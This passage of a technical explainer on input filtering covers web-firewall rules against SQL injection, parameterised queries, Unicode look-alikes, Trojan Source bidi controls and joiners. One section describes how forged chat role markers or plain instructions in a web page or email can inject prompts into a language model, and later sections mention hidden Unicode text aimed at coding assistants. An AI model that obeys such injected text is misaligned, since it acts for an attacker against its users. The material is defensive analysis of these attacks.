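All the rules so far describe attacks, which security engineers call the negative model. The positive model describes legitimate input and blocks everything else. A positive rule for the surname field might allow up to 60 characters, limited to letters (including non-English ones), spaces, hyphens and apostrophes. O'Brien passes, and `' OR '1'='1` fails because it contains digits and an equals sign, so no SQL-specific rule is needed.

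The positive model works best on fields with a narrow format, such as dates, postcodes and order numbers. Surnames are harder because the letters, spaces and apostrophes they need are enough to write SQL. A delivery note can contain nearly any text, so a positive rule for it would have to allow almost all input.

Someone also has to write a rule for every field and update it whenever the site changes. *WAPP* (2026) describes a system that learns the rules from live traffic instead. That traffic can include attacks, so WAPP discards requests that CRS has flagged, ignores sources that CRS flags repeatedly, and learns only from requests the application answered successfully. It also requires evidence from several sources, spread over at least 12 hours. These precautions make it harder to teach the system a bad rule, but they could also keep it from learning rare legitimate values. For example,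 if nobody with a name like O'Brien uses the site during the learning period, the learned surname rule may not allow apostrophes.

### How many attacks get through, and how many customers don't

*Protecting Web Applications using a Multimodal AI-based System* (2026) tested ModSecurity with CRS at level 1. A commercial security scanner sent 901 SQL injection attempts to a deliberately vulnerable practice site, and ModSecurity detected 792 (87.9%). The paper's proposed system detected 96.9% of SQL injection attempts.

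*Adversarial SQL Injection Generation with LLM-Based Architectures* (2026) reports similar figures for attack strings written by language models. The most successful of the seven generators tested got 16.26% of its strings past ModSecurity at level 1 and 14.74% past Coraza. Levels 2 and 3 blocked more. Of the strings that passed ModSecurity, 11.2% were malformed and another 29.3% were harmless expressions. Without them, the 16.26% would be a little under 10%. Two firewalls based on machine learning did far worse than the rule-based ones, letting through up to 80% and 92% of the strings from the generators most successful against them.

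Figures for false blocks are scarcer. Folini's tutorial comes with 10,000 harmless requests to a site running Drupal, a program for managing web content. With CRS 3.3.2 at level 4 and no exclusions, they set off more than 28,000 alarms. The default threshold of 5 would have blocked 4,986 of the requests, about half. A threshold of 10 would have blocked 1,423, and Cloudflare's threshold of 40 would have blocked 1,173. Folini designed the test to produce false alarms, by publishing articles about SQL injection and searching for SQL commands, so an ordinary site should have fewer. But the test does resemble a site where programmers discuss code. A context rule that blocks half of legitimate requests loses half of its advantage over a ban in the comparison used for spam filters.

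Asking a language model to judge each request doesn't yet solve the problem. In *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026), the models detected most attacks but flagged 28% to 40% of the 75 harmless cases. Burp Suite, a conventional security scanner, caught 104 of 117 attacks in the same test with no false alarms.

All of this assumes that the firewall and the application read the request in the same way. In *WAFFLED* (2025), Akhavani and colleagues tested five well-known firewalls and confirmed 1,207 cases in which a firewall let an attack through because it had parsed the request differently from the web software behind it. The CRS project's *CRS versions 4.28.0, 4.25.1 LTS and 3.3.10 released* (2026) describes a related flaw in how its rules handled XML, a format for structured data. The relevant rules inspected the text between tags but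 not the values inside them, so they missed attacks in those values, and a stricter paranoia level would not have helped.

### Sending the apostrophe as data

The shop can avoid the whole problem by changing how its program talks to the database. With a parameterised query, the program first sends the command with a placeholder where the surname belongs:

`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = ?`

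The database works out the structure of this command. The program then supplies the surname separately, and the database compares it with the stored names without looking for commands in it. A search for O'Brien finds Mr O'Brien, but a search for `' OR '1'='1` finds nobody, because no customer has that surname.

Older programs often escape the apostrophe instead, by doubling it to give `'O''Brien'`. This works when the programmer does it every time and follows the database's rules, but one omission is enough to allow an attack. Programmers who use parameters don't have to remember to escape individual characters.

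Placeholders can stand for values but not for the names of tables or columns, so if customers can choose how to sort a list, the program should accept only column names from a fixed set. They also don't stop a later program from pasting the stored string into a new query. Firewalls are still useful for old software that nobody can safely change, and as a second line of defence. But once the queries have parameters, the administrator can run the firewall at a level that lets through Mr O'Brien's message about his parcel.

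### Markers that separate the speakers in a chat

Role markers pose a problem for chat models similar to the one the apostrophe poses for web firewalls. The model receives a conversation as one sequence of tokens, and the software inserts markers to show where the developer's instructions end, where the user's turn begins and where the model should answer. Most of these markers are special tokens, which have reserved numbers in the model's vocabulary. People write them as readable strings, often a short label between angle brackets and vertical bars.

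Model documentation, tutorials, bug reports and source code all have to quote these strings. A programmer might ask a support chatbot why a model keeps printing its end-of-turn marker, and paste in the marker. An attacker might put the same string in a web page, followed by a marker for the developer's turn and a false instruction. If the software converts those strings into the real markers, the model receives what looks like a message from the developer.

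The tokeniser can handle such a string in three ways.

| Treatment | The programmer's question | The attacker's web page |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the text | Fails with an error | Never reaches the model |
| Convert the string to a control marker | Breaks the conversation in the middle | Forges a turn |
| Encode the string as ordinary text | Arrives as typed | Arrives as a quotation of a marker |

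By default, the `encode` function in OpenAI's tiktoken library raises an error if the text contains the string for any special token because, according to the documentation, such tokens could trick a model into unwanted behaviour. The error message identifies the problem, but a program that indexes technical documentation with the default setting will stop at the first page that quotes a marker. A developer can permit particular markers with the setting `allowed_special`, or pass an empty `disallowed_special` to have all of them encoded as ordinary text. Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many developers use to run open models, instead converts the strings into control markers by default.

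The third treatment is the closest equivalent of a parameterised query. The software encodes each message separately as ordinary text, then adds the real markers itself by their token numbers. If a program instead joins the whole conversation into one string before running the tokeniser, the tokeniser can't distinguish the program's markers from ones a user typed, just as the database couldn't distinguish the shop's apostrophes from the attacker's. Deleting marker strings from messages beforehand would also prevent forgery, but it would damage documentation and code that quote them.

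Encoding role markers in user text as ordinary text keeps that text from producing the reserved token numbers. But a model may still respond to a marker spelled out in ordinary tokens, because models have learned from text that describes these markers.

A plain sentence such as "Forward this email to the address below" is a bigger problem, because it contains no marker. A database can fix the command before it receives the surname, so nothing in the surname can change the command. A language model has no such step. It receives the developer's instructions and the text of a web page in the same sequence, and the same network processes both. Developers train models to give some turns more authority than others, but this learned tendency sometimes fails. The text of an email also has to influence the model, or the model couldn't summarise it.

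## Look-alike letters in domain names, identifiers and prose

The word "сircle" here begins with the Cyrillic letter с (U+0441) instead of the Latin c (U+0063). Like "paypal" with a Cyrillic а, it looks normal to a reader, but a search for the usual spelling misses it.

In a program, one look-alike letter can change what the code does. *Unicode Source Code Handling* (Leroy and Davis, 2024) gives a short C function that appears to set every entry of a matrix to zero. Its outer loop counts through the rows with the variable i, and its inner loop counts through the columns with a variable that looks the same but is the Cyrillic letter і (U+0456). The line that writes the zeros uses the Latin i for both row and column, so the function clears only the diagonal.

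A ban on letters outside the Latin alphabet would stop both tricks, but it would also block every message in Russian, Greek or Arabic. It would still let through "circ1e", with the digit 1 instead of the letter l, and "rnodern", which starts with r and n instead of m.

### Comparing skeletons

Davis and Suignard define a test for whether two strings look alike. A program reduces each string to a "skeleton", and the strings are confusable if their skeletons are identical:

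X ≅ Y if and only if skeleton(X) = skeleton(Y)

For text that runs from left to right, the program takes four steps:

1. Decompose the string with the normalisation form NFD, which splits é into e and an accent.
2. Remove characters that are invisible by default, such as joiners.
3. Replace each character with its prototype, which stands for a whole group of look-alikes. The prototypes come from a data file, confusables.txt, and a character that isn't in the file stays as it is.
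4. Decompose the result again.

If the string contains Hebrew or Arabic letters, the program first puts the characters in the order they appear on screen. Version 18.0 of the Unicode Consortium's standard keeps the same steps as version 17.0.

Suppose a site has a user called "circle", and someone tries to register a name with a Cyrillic с at the start, an invisible non-joiner after the r, and the digit 1 in place of the l.

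| Step | New name | Existing name |
|---|---|---|
| Start | U+0441 U+0069 U+0072 U+200C U+0063 U+0031 U+0065 | U+0063 U+0069 U+0072 U+0063 U+006C U+0065 |
| 1. Decompose | no change | no change |
| 2. Remove invisible characters | U+0441 U+0069 U+0072 U+0063 U+0031 U+0065 | no change |
| 3. Replace with prototypes | U+0063 U+0069 U+0072 U+0063 U+006C U+0065 | no change |
| 4. Decompose again | no change | no change |

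The skeletons match, so the site can refuse the new name. A prototype can be longer than the character it replaces. The letter m becomes r and n, so "rnodern" and "modern" have the same skeleton.

The table of prototypes began with programs that searched large numbers of fonts for identical shapes, and with lists from volunteers, including native speakers of languages with different writing systems. The people who compiled it removed pairs that were always distinct at common sizes. They also made the relation transitive, so if A resembles B and B resembles C, then A and C count as confusable even if nobody would mix them up. Davis and Suignard accept that this produces some wrong matches, because measuring how similar two characters are would need much more computation and better data.

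In *Unicode ships one confusable map. You need two*, the developer paultendo surveyed software that uses the table and found that some maintainers had adjusted it. The chat server Ergo's version of the test leaves out the rule for m to reduce false matches. The developer of libu8ident, a C library for checking identifiers, called the default list "extremely buggy". According to the Unicode Consortium's *BETA Unicode® 18.0.0*, the new version corrects several entries and adds others from a large backlog of public suggestions.

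### Words that mix scripts

The skeleton test needs two strings to compare. When a filter has only one, it can check whether that string mixes scripts. Unicode records which scripts use each character, and the filter takes the intersection of these sets over the whole string. If the intersection is empty, the string is mixed-script. "сircle" is mixed-script because its first letter is Cyrillic and the rest are Latin. Digits and most punctuation count as belonging to every script, so "circ1e", with the digit 1 in place of the letter l, passes.

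Some languages need several scripts at once. Japanese ordinarily uses three, so the standard adds "Japanese" to the script set of every character from any of them, and all the characters in a Japanese sentence then share that entry. Version 18.0 adds a similar entry for traditional Chinese characters combined with Latin letters. Such a string now counts as single-script, whereas version 17.0 treated it as mixed.

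Davis and Suignard turn these checks into six restriction levels for identifiers. Each level accepts everything that the one above it accepts.

| Level | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ASCII-only | Basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation | circle |
| Single script | Any one script | сігсӀе (all Cyrillic) |
| Highly restrictive | Latin with Chinese, Japanese or Korean | Tシャツ ("T-shirt" in Japanese) |
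| Moderately restrictive | Latin with one other widely used script, except Cyrillic or Greek | HTTPसर्वर ("HTTP server" in Hindi) |
| Minimally restrictive | Any mixture of scripts | Teχ |
| Unrestricted | Characters not recommended for identifiers | I♥NY |

The second level does not catch the Cyrillic string "ѕсоре", which looks like the English word "scope", because all its letters are Cyrillic and there is no mixture of scripts to detect. The two strings are whole-script confusables. A program can look for such pairs by checking whether any string written entirely in another script has the same skeleton, but Latin and Cyrillic share so many letter shapes that this check flags many ordinary words in both.

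The text around a word can help show whether it is a spoof. Davis and Suignard regard both circle.com and the all-Cyrillic сігсӀе.рф as normal. They suggest that a browser might warn about the Cyrillic name before .com or the Latin name before .рф. This isn't a firm rule, because some legitimate sites have a name in one script and an ending in another.

### How Chrome displays a domain name

Domain names with letters outside ASCII also have an ASCII spelling called punycode, which begins with xn--. For example, the German word "bücher" becomes xn--bcher-kva. When a name looks deceptive, Chrome displays the punycode but still opens the page, so an honest site flagged by mistake loses only its readable name.

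*Internationalized Domain Names (IDN) in Google Chrome*, from Chromium, the open-source project behind the browser, points out that many Chrome users don't read web addresses in Latin letters, and that showing punycode or warnings too widely would make the web harder for them to use.

Paultendo counts 13 steps in Chrome's policy. One checks scripts at about the "highly restrictive" level, which allows Latin with Chinese, Japanese or Korean. Chrome used to apply the moderate level. Chromium explained that the registries for the major domain endings already refused most other mixtures, so the change would do honest owners little harm. The stricter rule mattered for endings whose registries were less careful.

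The whole-script check has been harder to get right. Chromium turned it off in an earlier revision of the policy because it would have flagged "bücher", the Swedish "färgbolaget" and even рф, the ending of Russia's Cyrillic domains. The developers kept a separate check for mixed-script confusables, which flagged "gօօgle" with two Armenian letters. Chrome now tests single-script names for whole-script confusables again. It also compares each name's skeleton with the skeletons of top domains on a preloaded list, which supplies the second string that the skeleton test needs. That comparison doesn't protect a small bank whose domain isn't on the list.

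Other rules deal with particular characters. Chrome doesn't accept names that mix numbering systems, because the Bengali digit four, ৪, looks like an 8. It also rejects four Japanese katakana letters, including ノ, when they stand between letters from non-Japanese scripts, where a reader could take them for a slash. It allows them in Japanese words, where they cause no trouble.

Browsers differ in which look-alike domain names they display as written. A Firefox bug report describes a name consisting of "google" preceded by the katakana mark ー, which Japanese needs for long vowels. Firefox displayed the name as written, while Chrome showed punycode. According to paultendo, Firefox relies on script restrictions alone and doesn't compare skeletons.

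There is little evidence on how well these policies work. *Assessing Browser-level Defense against IDN-based Phishing* (Hu, Jan and colleagues, 2021) found that Chrome had reversed some of its rules and allowed certain look-alike names again. In the paper's user study, names that got past the browsers' defences were still highly deceptive. Nobody seems to have published a count of legitimate names that Chrome shows as punycode, so the false-block rate is unknown. Chrome's password manager adds a defence that doesn't depend on appearance, because it fills in a password only if the domain matches exactly.

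Registries can prevent some of these conflicts before a browser is involved. Under one type of rule, either of two look-alike names can be registered, but the first one registered blocks the other. A table from IANA, which coordinates the internet's top-level names, pairs Latin a with Cyrillic а and Latin c with Cyrillic с for this purpose, without removing any letters from either alphabet.

### Variable names in separate pieces

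A ban on mixed scripts would inconvenience programmers who don't work in English. A Russian programmer might call a class HTTPОтвет, meaning "HTTP response". Leroy and Davis consider such names normal because technical terms often stay in Latin letters while the rest of the program is in another language.

Their example also shows how an honest programmer can create a look-alike by accident. The programmer types HTTPO, notices that the next letters are coming out in Latin, deletes them, switches the keyboard to Russian and types the rest, but the O stays Latin. Later the programmer types the name correctly, with a Cyrillic О, and the compiler reports that no such class exists. The programmer can't see why, because the two letters look the same on screen.

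Leroy and Davis propose splitting the name where a reader would see a break, such as before a capital followed by a small letter, or at an underscore. The correct name splits into HTTP and Ответ, each in one script. The mistyped name splits into HTTP and Oтвет, and the second chunk mixes a Latin O with four Cyrillic letters.

A chunk that mixes scripts is "confusing", and triggers a warning, only if it goes beyond the highly restrictive level and also looks like a string written entirely in one of its own scripts. The mistyped Oтвет looks like the Cyrillic Ответ, so the programmer gets a warning. The name Δt, which physicists use for an interval of time, also mixes scripts, but it passes because no Greek letter looks like t and no Latin letter looks like Δ, so readers can see the mixture.

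The chunk rule can't catch the Cyrillic і in the matrix function because that letter is a chunk by itself and so contains only one script. To catch it, software has to compare the skeletons of different names in the program. An editor might compare all the names in one file, while the Rust compiler compares all those in a package. A compiler could also compare only names visible from the same place, which avoids warnings about unrelated local variables but is the hardest version to build.

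Leroy and Davis advise against highlighting every letter that resembles an ASCII one. In a program with Russian identifiers, this would produce so many false alarms that programmers would turn the highlighting off, even though they are the most likely to leave a Latin letter in a Russian word.

Normalization can also merge mathematical symbols that a programmer meant to keep distinct. In a Python function for gravitational acceleration, 𝒓 might be a vector and r its length. Python applies NFKC to variable names, which turns 𝒓 into r, so the length overwrites the vector and the function returns a single number instead of a vector. paultendo reports that Rust's designers chose NFC partly because mathematicians want to use symbols such as π and its variant ϖ side by side.

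### Why not replace the text with its skeleton?

Skeletons are a poor substitute for the incoming text that an AI system reads. Davis and Suignard warn against using them to normalise identifiers, and compare a skeleton to a hash code, a value that a program computes for comparison and doesn't show to anyone. The table can change with each version of Unicode, so a site that stores skeletons has to recompute them after an update.

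Replacing text with its skeleton would garble Russian prose. The phrase "сахар и сода" means "sugar and soda". Most of its letters have Latin prototypes, but и and д don't, so the skeleton is "caxap и coдa". The first word is now entirely Latin and meaningless, and the last mixes Latin and Cyrillic. "сахар" probably appears many thousands of times in a language model's training text, and "caxap" hardly ever. The model may still interpret the phrase correctly, but the filter has made an ordinary recipe harder to read. A later filter that checks for mixed scripts will flag "coдa" as a forgery.

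Replacing characters with their prototypes also damages English text. Capital I and the digit 1 become small l, and the digit 0 becomes capital O, so "Invoice 101" turns into "lnvoice lOl" and the system loses the invoice number.

### Matching on a folded copy

A filter can instead make a skeleton of the text, search that copy, and pass on the original, so Russian users' messages arrive intact. The filter has to fold its search terms in the same way. Folding turns m into r and n, so the filter must search for "adrnin" rather than "admin". It also has to record where each folded character came from, because folding can change the length of the text.

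That record lets it check a match against the original before acting. If the original has "аdmin" with a Cyrillic а and four Latin letters, the match is suspicious. But the Russian word "сор", meaning litter, also folds to "cop", so a filter that blocked every such match would block legitimate Russian text. The chunk rule would leave "сор" alone because it is all Cyrillic. The surrounding words can then show whether it is part of a Russian sentence or a substitute for "cop" in an English one, though they may not be enough in a bilingual message.

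Some sites are stricter about user names. Paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* recommends applying NFKC and then rejecting any name that still contains a look-alike of a Latin letter, rather than replacing the look-alike with that letter. The Russian letters а, е and о are all look-alikes, so this rule rejects most Russian words. It suits a site whose user names are all in Latin letters but would be a poor choice for free text.

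The 31 characters that paultendo's title refers to, counted with Unicode 16.0 data, are those that NFKC and the confusables table convert differently. The clearest example is ſ, the long s of eighteenth-century printing. NFKC converts it to s because it is a form of that letter, while the table converts it to f because the two look alike. A filter that uses only skeletons therefore reduces "ſteve" to "fteve" and misses the clash with "steve".

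The other 30 are decorative forms of I, 0 and 1, and they matter less. The plain characters have the same prototypes as the decorative ones, so NFKC followed by a full skeleton gives the same result as the skeleton alone. This stops being true if the program lowercases the text in between, because a capital I then becomes i instead of l. Ergo's developers compute the skeleton first and then change the case.

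A folded copy misses look-alikes that the table omits. In version 17.0 the table had no entry for the Georgian letter ი, which paultendo found moderately similar to o in four fonts. Davis and Suignard also mention the Tamil word *shri*, which has two spellings that look identical on common platforms, although the table doesn't connect them. The table records what people confuse on a screen, which may differ from what a language model confuses.

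The filter also needs a list of words to look for. A browser can load a list of popular domains, and a compiler has the other names in the program, but nobody has a complete list of the wordings a prompt injection might use.

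## Text-direction controls in source code after Trojan Source

Bidi controls change the order in which letters appear on the screen without changing the letters themselves, whereas a look-alike letter misleads a reader about one character.

### Stored order and display order

Computers store text in the order people write and read it. Hebrew and Arabic are displayed from right to left, but numbers and English names within them run from left to right, so one line may need both directions. The Unicode Consortium (2025) specifies the bidirectional algorithm, which determines the display order. Each letter has a fixed direction, digits have a weaker one, and spaces and most punctuation marks take theirs from the surrounding text.

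The result is usually right without help. Mistakes occur mostly where the text changes direction, as in this example from the Consortium, in which capitals stand for right-to-left letters.

| | Text |
|---|---|
| Stored | he said "I NEED WATER!", and expired. |
| Displayed by default | he said "RETAW DEEN I!", and expired. |
| Displayed with a right-to-left mark after the "!" | he said "!RETAW DEEN I", and expired. |

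Arabic is read from right to left, so the exclamation mark at the end of the Arabic quotation belongs on the left. By default it appears on the right, because it falls between a right-to-left word and a left-to-right one, and the algorithm gives it the direction of the whole sentence. If an invisible right-to-left mark follows it, the exclamation mark has right-to-left characters on both sides and moves to the left.

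Marks are the mildest of the bidi controls.

| Control | Code points | Effect | Closing character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | U+200E, U+200F, U+061C | Acts like an invisible letter with a direction | None needed |
| Embedding | U+202A, U+202B | Sets the main direction of a passage | U+202C |
| Override | U+202D, U+202E | Forces every character in a passage into one direction | U+202C |
| Isolate | U+2066, U+2067, U+2068 | Sets the direction of a passage and separates it from its surroundings | U+2069 |

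A mark isn't enough when an English sentence quotes an Arabic title that contains an English word. The title then needs an embedding or an isolate, but an embedding can change the display order of the text next to it. In another of the Consortium's examples, an Arabic book title ends in "java" and is followed by a dash and the price $19.95. If the writer puts the title in an embedding, the price moves to the other side of the title, because the software treats the number as part of the right-to-left text before it. With an isolate, the price stays in place. Overrides have fewer legitimate uses. One is to make a part number that mixes Latin letters, digits and Hebrew letters run from right to left.

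A text-direction control is open if its closing character is missing. It then affects the text up to the end of the paragraph, which in a source file is usually the end of the line. A sanitiser that deletes the closing character but keeps the opening one leaves the control open.

Legitimate text can also contain direction controls that nobody typed. The Unicode Consortium suggests that programs always wrap a name or title in U+2068 and U+2069 when they insert it into a template without knowing its direction.

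### One file, two readings

A compiler processes characters in the order they are stored, while a reviewer sees them in the order they are displayed. In 2021, Boucher and Anderson showed in *Trojan Source* that an attacker can use bidi controls to write code that looks harmless to a reviewer but does something else when it runs.

Most programming languages reject control characters among their commands but allow almost anything inside comments, which the compiler skips, and strings, which are pieces of text in quotation marks. The bidirectional algorithm ignores where a comment or string ends, so a control character inside one can reorder the code beside it on the screen. In one demonstration, a check for administrator rights appears to guard a line of code but is actually part of a comment, so the check never runs. The attack worked in all 12 languages that Boucher and Anderson tried, including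 C, Python, Rust and SQL.

One of the 12 already had a partial ban. The compiler for Solidity, a language for blockchain contracts, rejected embeddings and overrides but accepted isolates, which made the ban useless.

Boucher and Anderson warned 19 companies and organisations before publishing the Trojan Source attack, and nine committed to a fix. Java's maintainers considered the attack a problem for code editors and did not change the language. Other maintainers changed their compilers but adopted different policies.

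### GCC looks for open controls

Polacek (2021), in *Implement warning for Unicode bidi override characters [CVE-2021-42574]*, wrote that this was "not a compiler bug" but added a warning to GCC, a widely used free compiler, in version 12. By default, GCC warns only when a comment, string or variable name ends with a control still open. It keeps a list for each one, adding every opening control and removing it at the matching closing character, so controls can be nested.

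This is a simple form of context-sensitive allowlisting. Hebrew text passes if it contains no controls or is in a closed isolate. Administrators of stricter projects can choose the `any` setting, which warns about every control.

GCC's warning about text-direction controls was hard to understand at first because it printed the suspicious line with the controls still active. According to Red Hat's *Prevent Trojan Source attacks GCC 12* (2022), this confused even David Malcolm, one of its developers. GCC now prints each control as a visible code such as `<U+202E>`, so the rest of the line appears in its stored order.

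Boucher and Anderson prefer the pairing rule to a full ban, which would penalise people who need controls in their comments. They also write that closing every control makes it impossible to distort code outside the comment or string. This is not always true of embeddings, since the price after the Arabic book title moved even though the embedding around the title was closed.

The rule can also flag legitimate code. LibreOffice, a free office suite, puts a left-to-right override before some text and relies on the end of the paragraph to close it. The programmer had written the override as `\u202D`, an escape sequence that is visible in an editor. Bergmann (2022), in *[12 Regression] -Wbidi-chars should not warn about UCNs*, reported the warning, which stopped LibreOffice from building with the development version of GCC 12. Ten days later, Polacek changed the default so that GCC ignores escaped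 controls.

The best count of false alarms comes from a search that GitHub ran for Boucher and Anderson. It looked for direction controls left open in comments and strings, across more than 1 billion public commits from January to mid-October 2021. It found 7,444 commits, fewer than one in 130,000, and 2,096 of the files were still public in October. False positives made up 98.8% of the results. They included file paths that began with an embedding character, badly formed strings in right-to-left languages and templates for translated messages. Boucher and Anderson suspect that faulty developer tools inserted most of the controls.

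The other 1.2% included deliberately obscured JavaScript, a security tool's example of the trick, and experiments by two recipients of the confidential warning. Even if all of these count as attacks, the comparison of harms used for spam filters favours blocking only when one missed attack does more harm than about 82 false blocks. An honest programmer can usually repair a blocked string in minutes, so a hidden flaw in widely used software could easily do that much harm. GCC's warning is less disruptive than a block because the program still compiles by default. The search ignored closed controls, so it doesn't show how many more honest files a full ban would affect.

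### Rust rejects them, and GitHub leaves it to the reader

Rust's developers chose the stricter policy, described in the Rust Security Response WG's *Security advisory for rustc (CVE-2021-42574)* (2021). By default, Rust 1.56.1 refuses to compile a file that has any of nine text-direction controls in a comment or string, whether or not they are closed. Before the release, the developers searched every version of every package published on crates.io, Rust's public package library. Only five packages contained the controls, and none used them maliciously.

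The error message suggests replacing the control with an escape sequence. This preserves the program's output but can mislead people reading the source. Leroy and Davis give the example of an Arabic string that means "YouTube is a subsidiary of Google". The string displays correctly in the source when it contains the invisible characters themselves, but when they are written as escape sequences, it appears to mean that Google is a subsidiary of YouTube. Escape sequences don't help in comments, because nothing converts them back into controls.

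Rust's list of nine banned controls omits the three directional marks. On the day of the release, Wilk (2021) asked in *CVE-2021-42574* whether the omission was intentional. Leroy and Davis show a Rust statement that contains no controls except marks and appears to shift a number's bits to the right but shifts them to the left. However, Rust accepts marks wherever it accepts a space, and programmers can use them there to make Hebrew or Arabic variable names display properly. Banning the marks would prevent this use.

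GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* describes a banner on files that contain such text, which GitHub doesn't block. Readers may ignore the banner if the use is "intentional and not malformed", and GitHub advises them to check the file in an editor that displays the hidden characters. Honest authors can keep using text-direction controls, but a reviewer who doesn't know Hebrew has to decide whether a Hebrew string needs them. In a project full of Arabic translations, reviewers may see the banner so often that they stop checking.

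The table compares how the policies treat honest files.

| Honest content | GCC 12, default | GCC 12, `any` | Rust 1.56.1, default | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew comment without controls | No warning | No warning | Compiles | No banner |
| Hebrew phrase in a closed isolate | No warning | Warning | Error | Banner |
| File path in a string with an open embedding | Warning | Warning | Error | Banner |
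| Control written as an escape sequence | No warning | No warning | Compiles | No banner |

### The Hebrew-alphabet loop

Leroy and Davis's standard, UTS #55, is the Unicode Consortium's response to Trojan Source. It states that forbidding the controls is not the solution, and it includes an example of misleading code that contains none of them. In the example, a loop in the language Ada appears to run through the Hebrew alphabet from alef, the first letter, to tav, the last, but tav comes first in the file. Only punctuation and spaces separate the two letters, so the bidirectional algorithm treats the whole stretch as right-to-left text and displays alef on the left. Ada treats a range from tav to alef as empty, so the loop never runs.

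None of the policies in the table would flag this file. *Source Code Handling* (Davis, 2023) gives a similar pair of variable names that look identical on screen, although one is A, alef, 1 and the other is A, 1, alef.

Ordinary translation can scramble how code is displayed in the same way. Leroy and Davis take a line of C# that prints an error message and translate the message and one variable name into Hebrew. A plain-text display then splits the message in two and shows the variables in the wrong order. The program still works, but even its author may struggle to read it.

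### Displaying code by its structure

Leroy and Davis therefore want editors to display code according to its structure. The editor divides each line into indivisible units, such as a variable name, an operator or the contents of a string. It arranges these units in a fixed direction, normally left to right, and applies the bidirectional algorithm separately inside each one. Hebrew words then read correctly, and text in a comment can't reorder the code outside it. In the Ada loop, tav appears on the left, where the programmer can see the mistake.

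An editor that arranges source code from left to right has to order units larger than single characters. If it forced every Arabic letter into left-to-right order, a string that looked like the Arabic for "welcome" could print "forbidden father". Visual Studio and, since version 1.66, Visual Studio Code use this method, with a small difference in how they display comments. Strings that contain another computer language, such as search patterns, need further analysis, and an editor that skips it can still show a pattern containing Hebrew in a misleading order.

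Programmers also read code in emails, terminals and error messages, where the software doesn't analyse the code's structure. For these cases, Leroy and Davis specify a tool that inserts the right controls automatically. It removes existing marks from the spaces between units, adds a left-to-right mark after any unit that might end in right-to-left text, and puts an isolate at the start of any comment that begins with right-to-left text. It reports an error if a string contains an open control. Maintainers can require every contribution to go through the tool, so that the code looks the same to all reviewers. The tool works only in languages that ignore marks between units or treat them as spaces, as Ada 2012 and Rust do.

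The tool's output conflicts with the compiler policies of 2021. The tool adds U+2068 to comments that begin in Hebrew, and Rust 1.56.1 rejects that character in comments. If a comment runs to the end of the line, the tool leaves the isolate opened by U+2068 unclosed, because the line break will close it. GCC should warn about the unclosed isolate under its own rule, although no code follows the comment that could be distorted.

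### When a ban is reasonable

Many projects contain no right-to-left text. Malcolm searched GCC's source and found non-ASCII characters only in comments, generally in contributors' names. A ban on bidi controls would affect almost nothing in such a project, and it is easier to check than the pairing rule. Boucher and Anderson think a ban may well be enough in most settings.

The Hebrew-alphabet loop is a weaker objection in these projects. An attacker could still submit code containing Hebrew letters, but a reviewer would see them and wonder why they were there, whereas an invisible control character could go unnoticed.

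Choosing a compiler's default for everyone is harder. In favour of Rust's ban, programmers who need the controls will learn of it from an error message and can turn it off, whereas English-speaking programmers may never think of turning a ban on. Rust's search found the controls in five packages, which suggests that few people would have to turn the ban off. But that count leaves out people who would have written Arabic comments if the tools had displayed them properly, and nearly all the inconvenience falls on people who write in right-to-left scripts. Malcolm, who uses only ASCII in code, acknowledged a likely "Anglocentric bias".

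A project can avoid most of this conflict by applying different rules to different folders. For example, it might ban the controls in program code but allow them in translation files if they are closed.

### When an AI system is one of the readers

People now also review commands that AI coding agents propose to run. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) lists Trojan Source among the risks of these agents, because someone who approves a command with administrator rights may be approving a different one from what the screen shows.

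In May 2025 GitHub added a second banner, which warns about hidden Unicode text in general. It says such text can make code appear one way and "be interpreted another way, especially by AI". The 2021 banner dealt with differences between what a person sees and what a compiler processes. The newer one also covers invisible text aimed at a language model, such as instructions hidden in a coding assistant's configuration files.

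A language model, like a compiler, receives text in its stored order. Bidi controls add some unusual tokens but don't rearrange the words for the model, so they mislead the person checking its work. An approval prompt can print the controls as visible codes, as GCC does in its warnings. The command may look ugly, but the person sees it in the order the computer will run it. The agent's incoming text can keep its controls, including the isolates that a template put around an Arabic customer's name.

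## Invisible joiners in Persian, Malayalam and Sinhala

An invisible joiner can be part of a word's spelling. In Persian, نامهای means "names". Adding a zero width non-joiner (ZWNJ, U+200C) after the fourth letter makes it نامه‌ای, which means "a letter" (as in mail). The ZWNJ is invisible and only stops the letters on either side from connecting.

| Meaning | Code points |
|---|---|
| "names" | U+0646 U+0627 U+0645 U+0647 U+0627 U+06CC |
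| "a letter" | U+0646 U+0627 U+0645 U+0647 U+200C U+0627 U+06CC |

Davis and Suignard give this example along with one from Malayalam and one from Sinhala. In both scripts, a consonant has a built-in vowel, and a mark called a virama removes it. Two consonants with a virama between them often merge into one combined shape. The Malayalam word for "eyewitness", ദൃക്‌സാക്ഷി, needs a ZWNJ to keep two of its consonants apart, and is misspelled without it. The Sinhala name of Sri Lanka, ශ්‍රී ලංකා, needs the opposite character, the zero width joiner (ZWJ, U+200D), to form the combined shape in "Sri". Readers can still make out the name without the space, but Davis and Suignard call its appearance without the ZWJ unacceptable.

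They point out that a blanket ban on joiners would spoil common words like these, even in identifiers. But a joiner in the middle of "delete" hides the word from a filter that searches for it, two user names can differ only by a joiner, and a long run of joiners can encode a message.

### Three places where a joiner belongs

Davis and Suignard recommend allowing joiners in identifiers only where the script needs them, and define three such contexts.

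| Rule | Joiner | Where it may stand | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | ZWNJ | Between two letters that would otherwise connect | `$LJ $T* ZWNJ $T* $RJ` |
| A2 | ZWNJ | After a virama, with a letter before the virama and another after the ZWNJ | `$L $M* $V $M₁* ZWNJ $M₁* $L` |
| B | ZWJ | After a letter and a virama, unless a dependent vowel sign comes next | `$L $M* $V $M₁* ZWJ (?!$D)` |

In the patterns, an asterisk means "zero or more". LJ is a letter that can connect to the next letter, and RJ is a letter that can connect to the previous one. T stands for characters that don't interrupt a connection, such as Arabic vowel marks. L is any letter, V is a virama, and M and M₁ are combining marks. `(?!$D)` at the end of rule B means "not followed by a dependent vowel sign". The whole sequence must also be in one script and in NFC.

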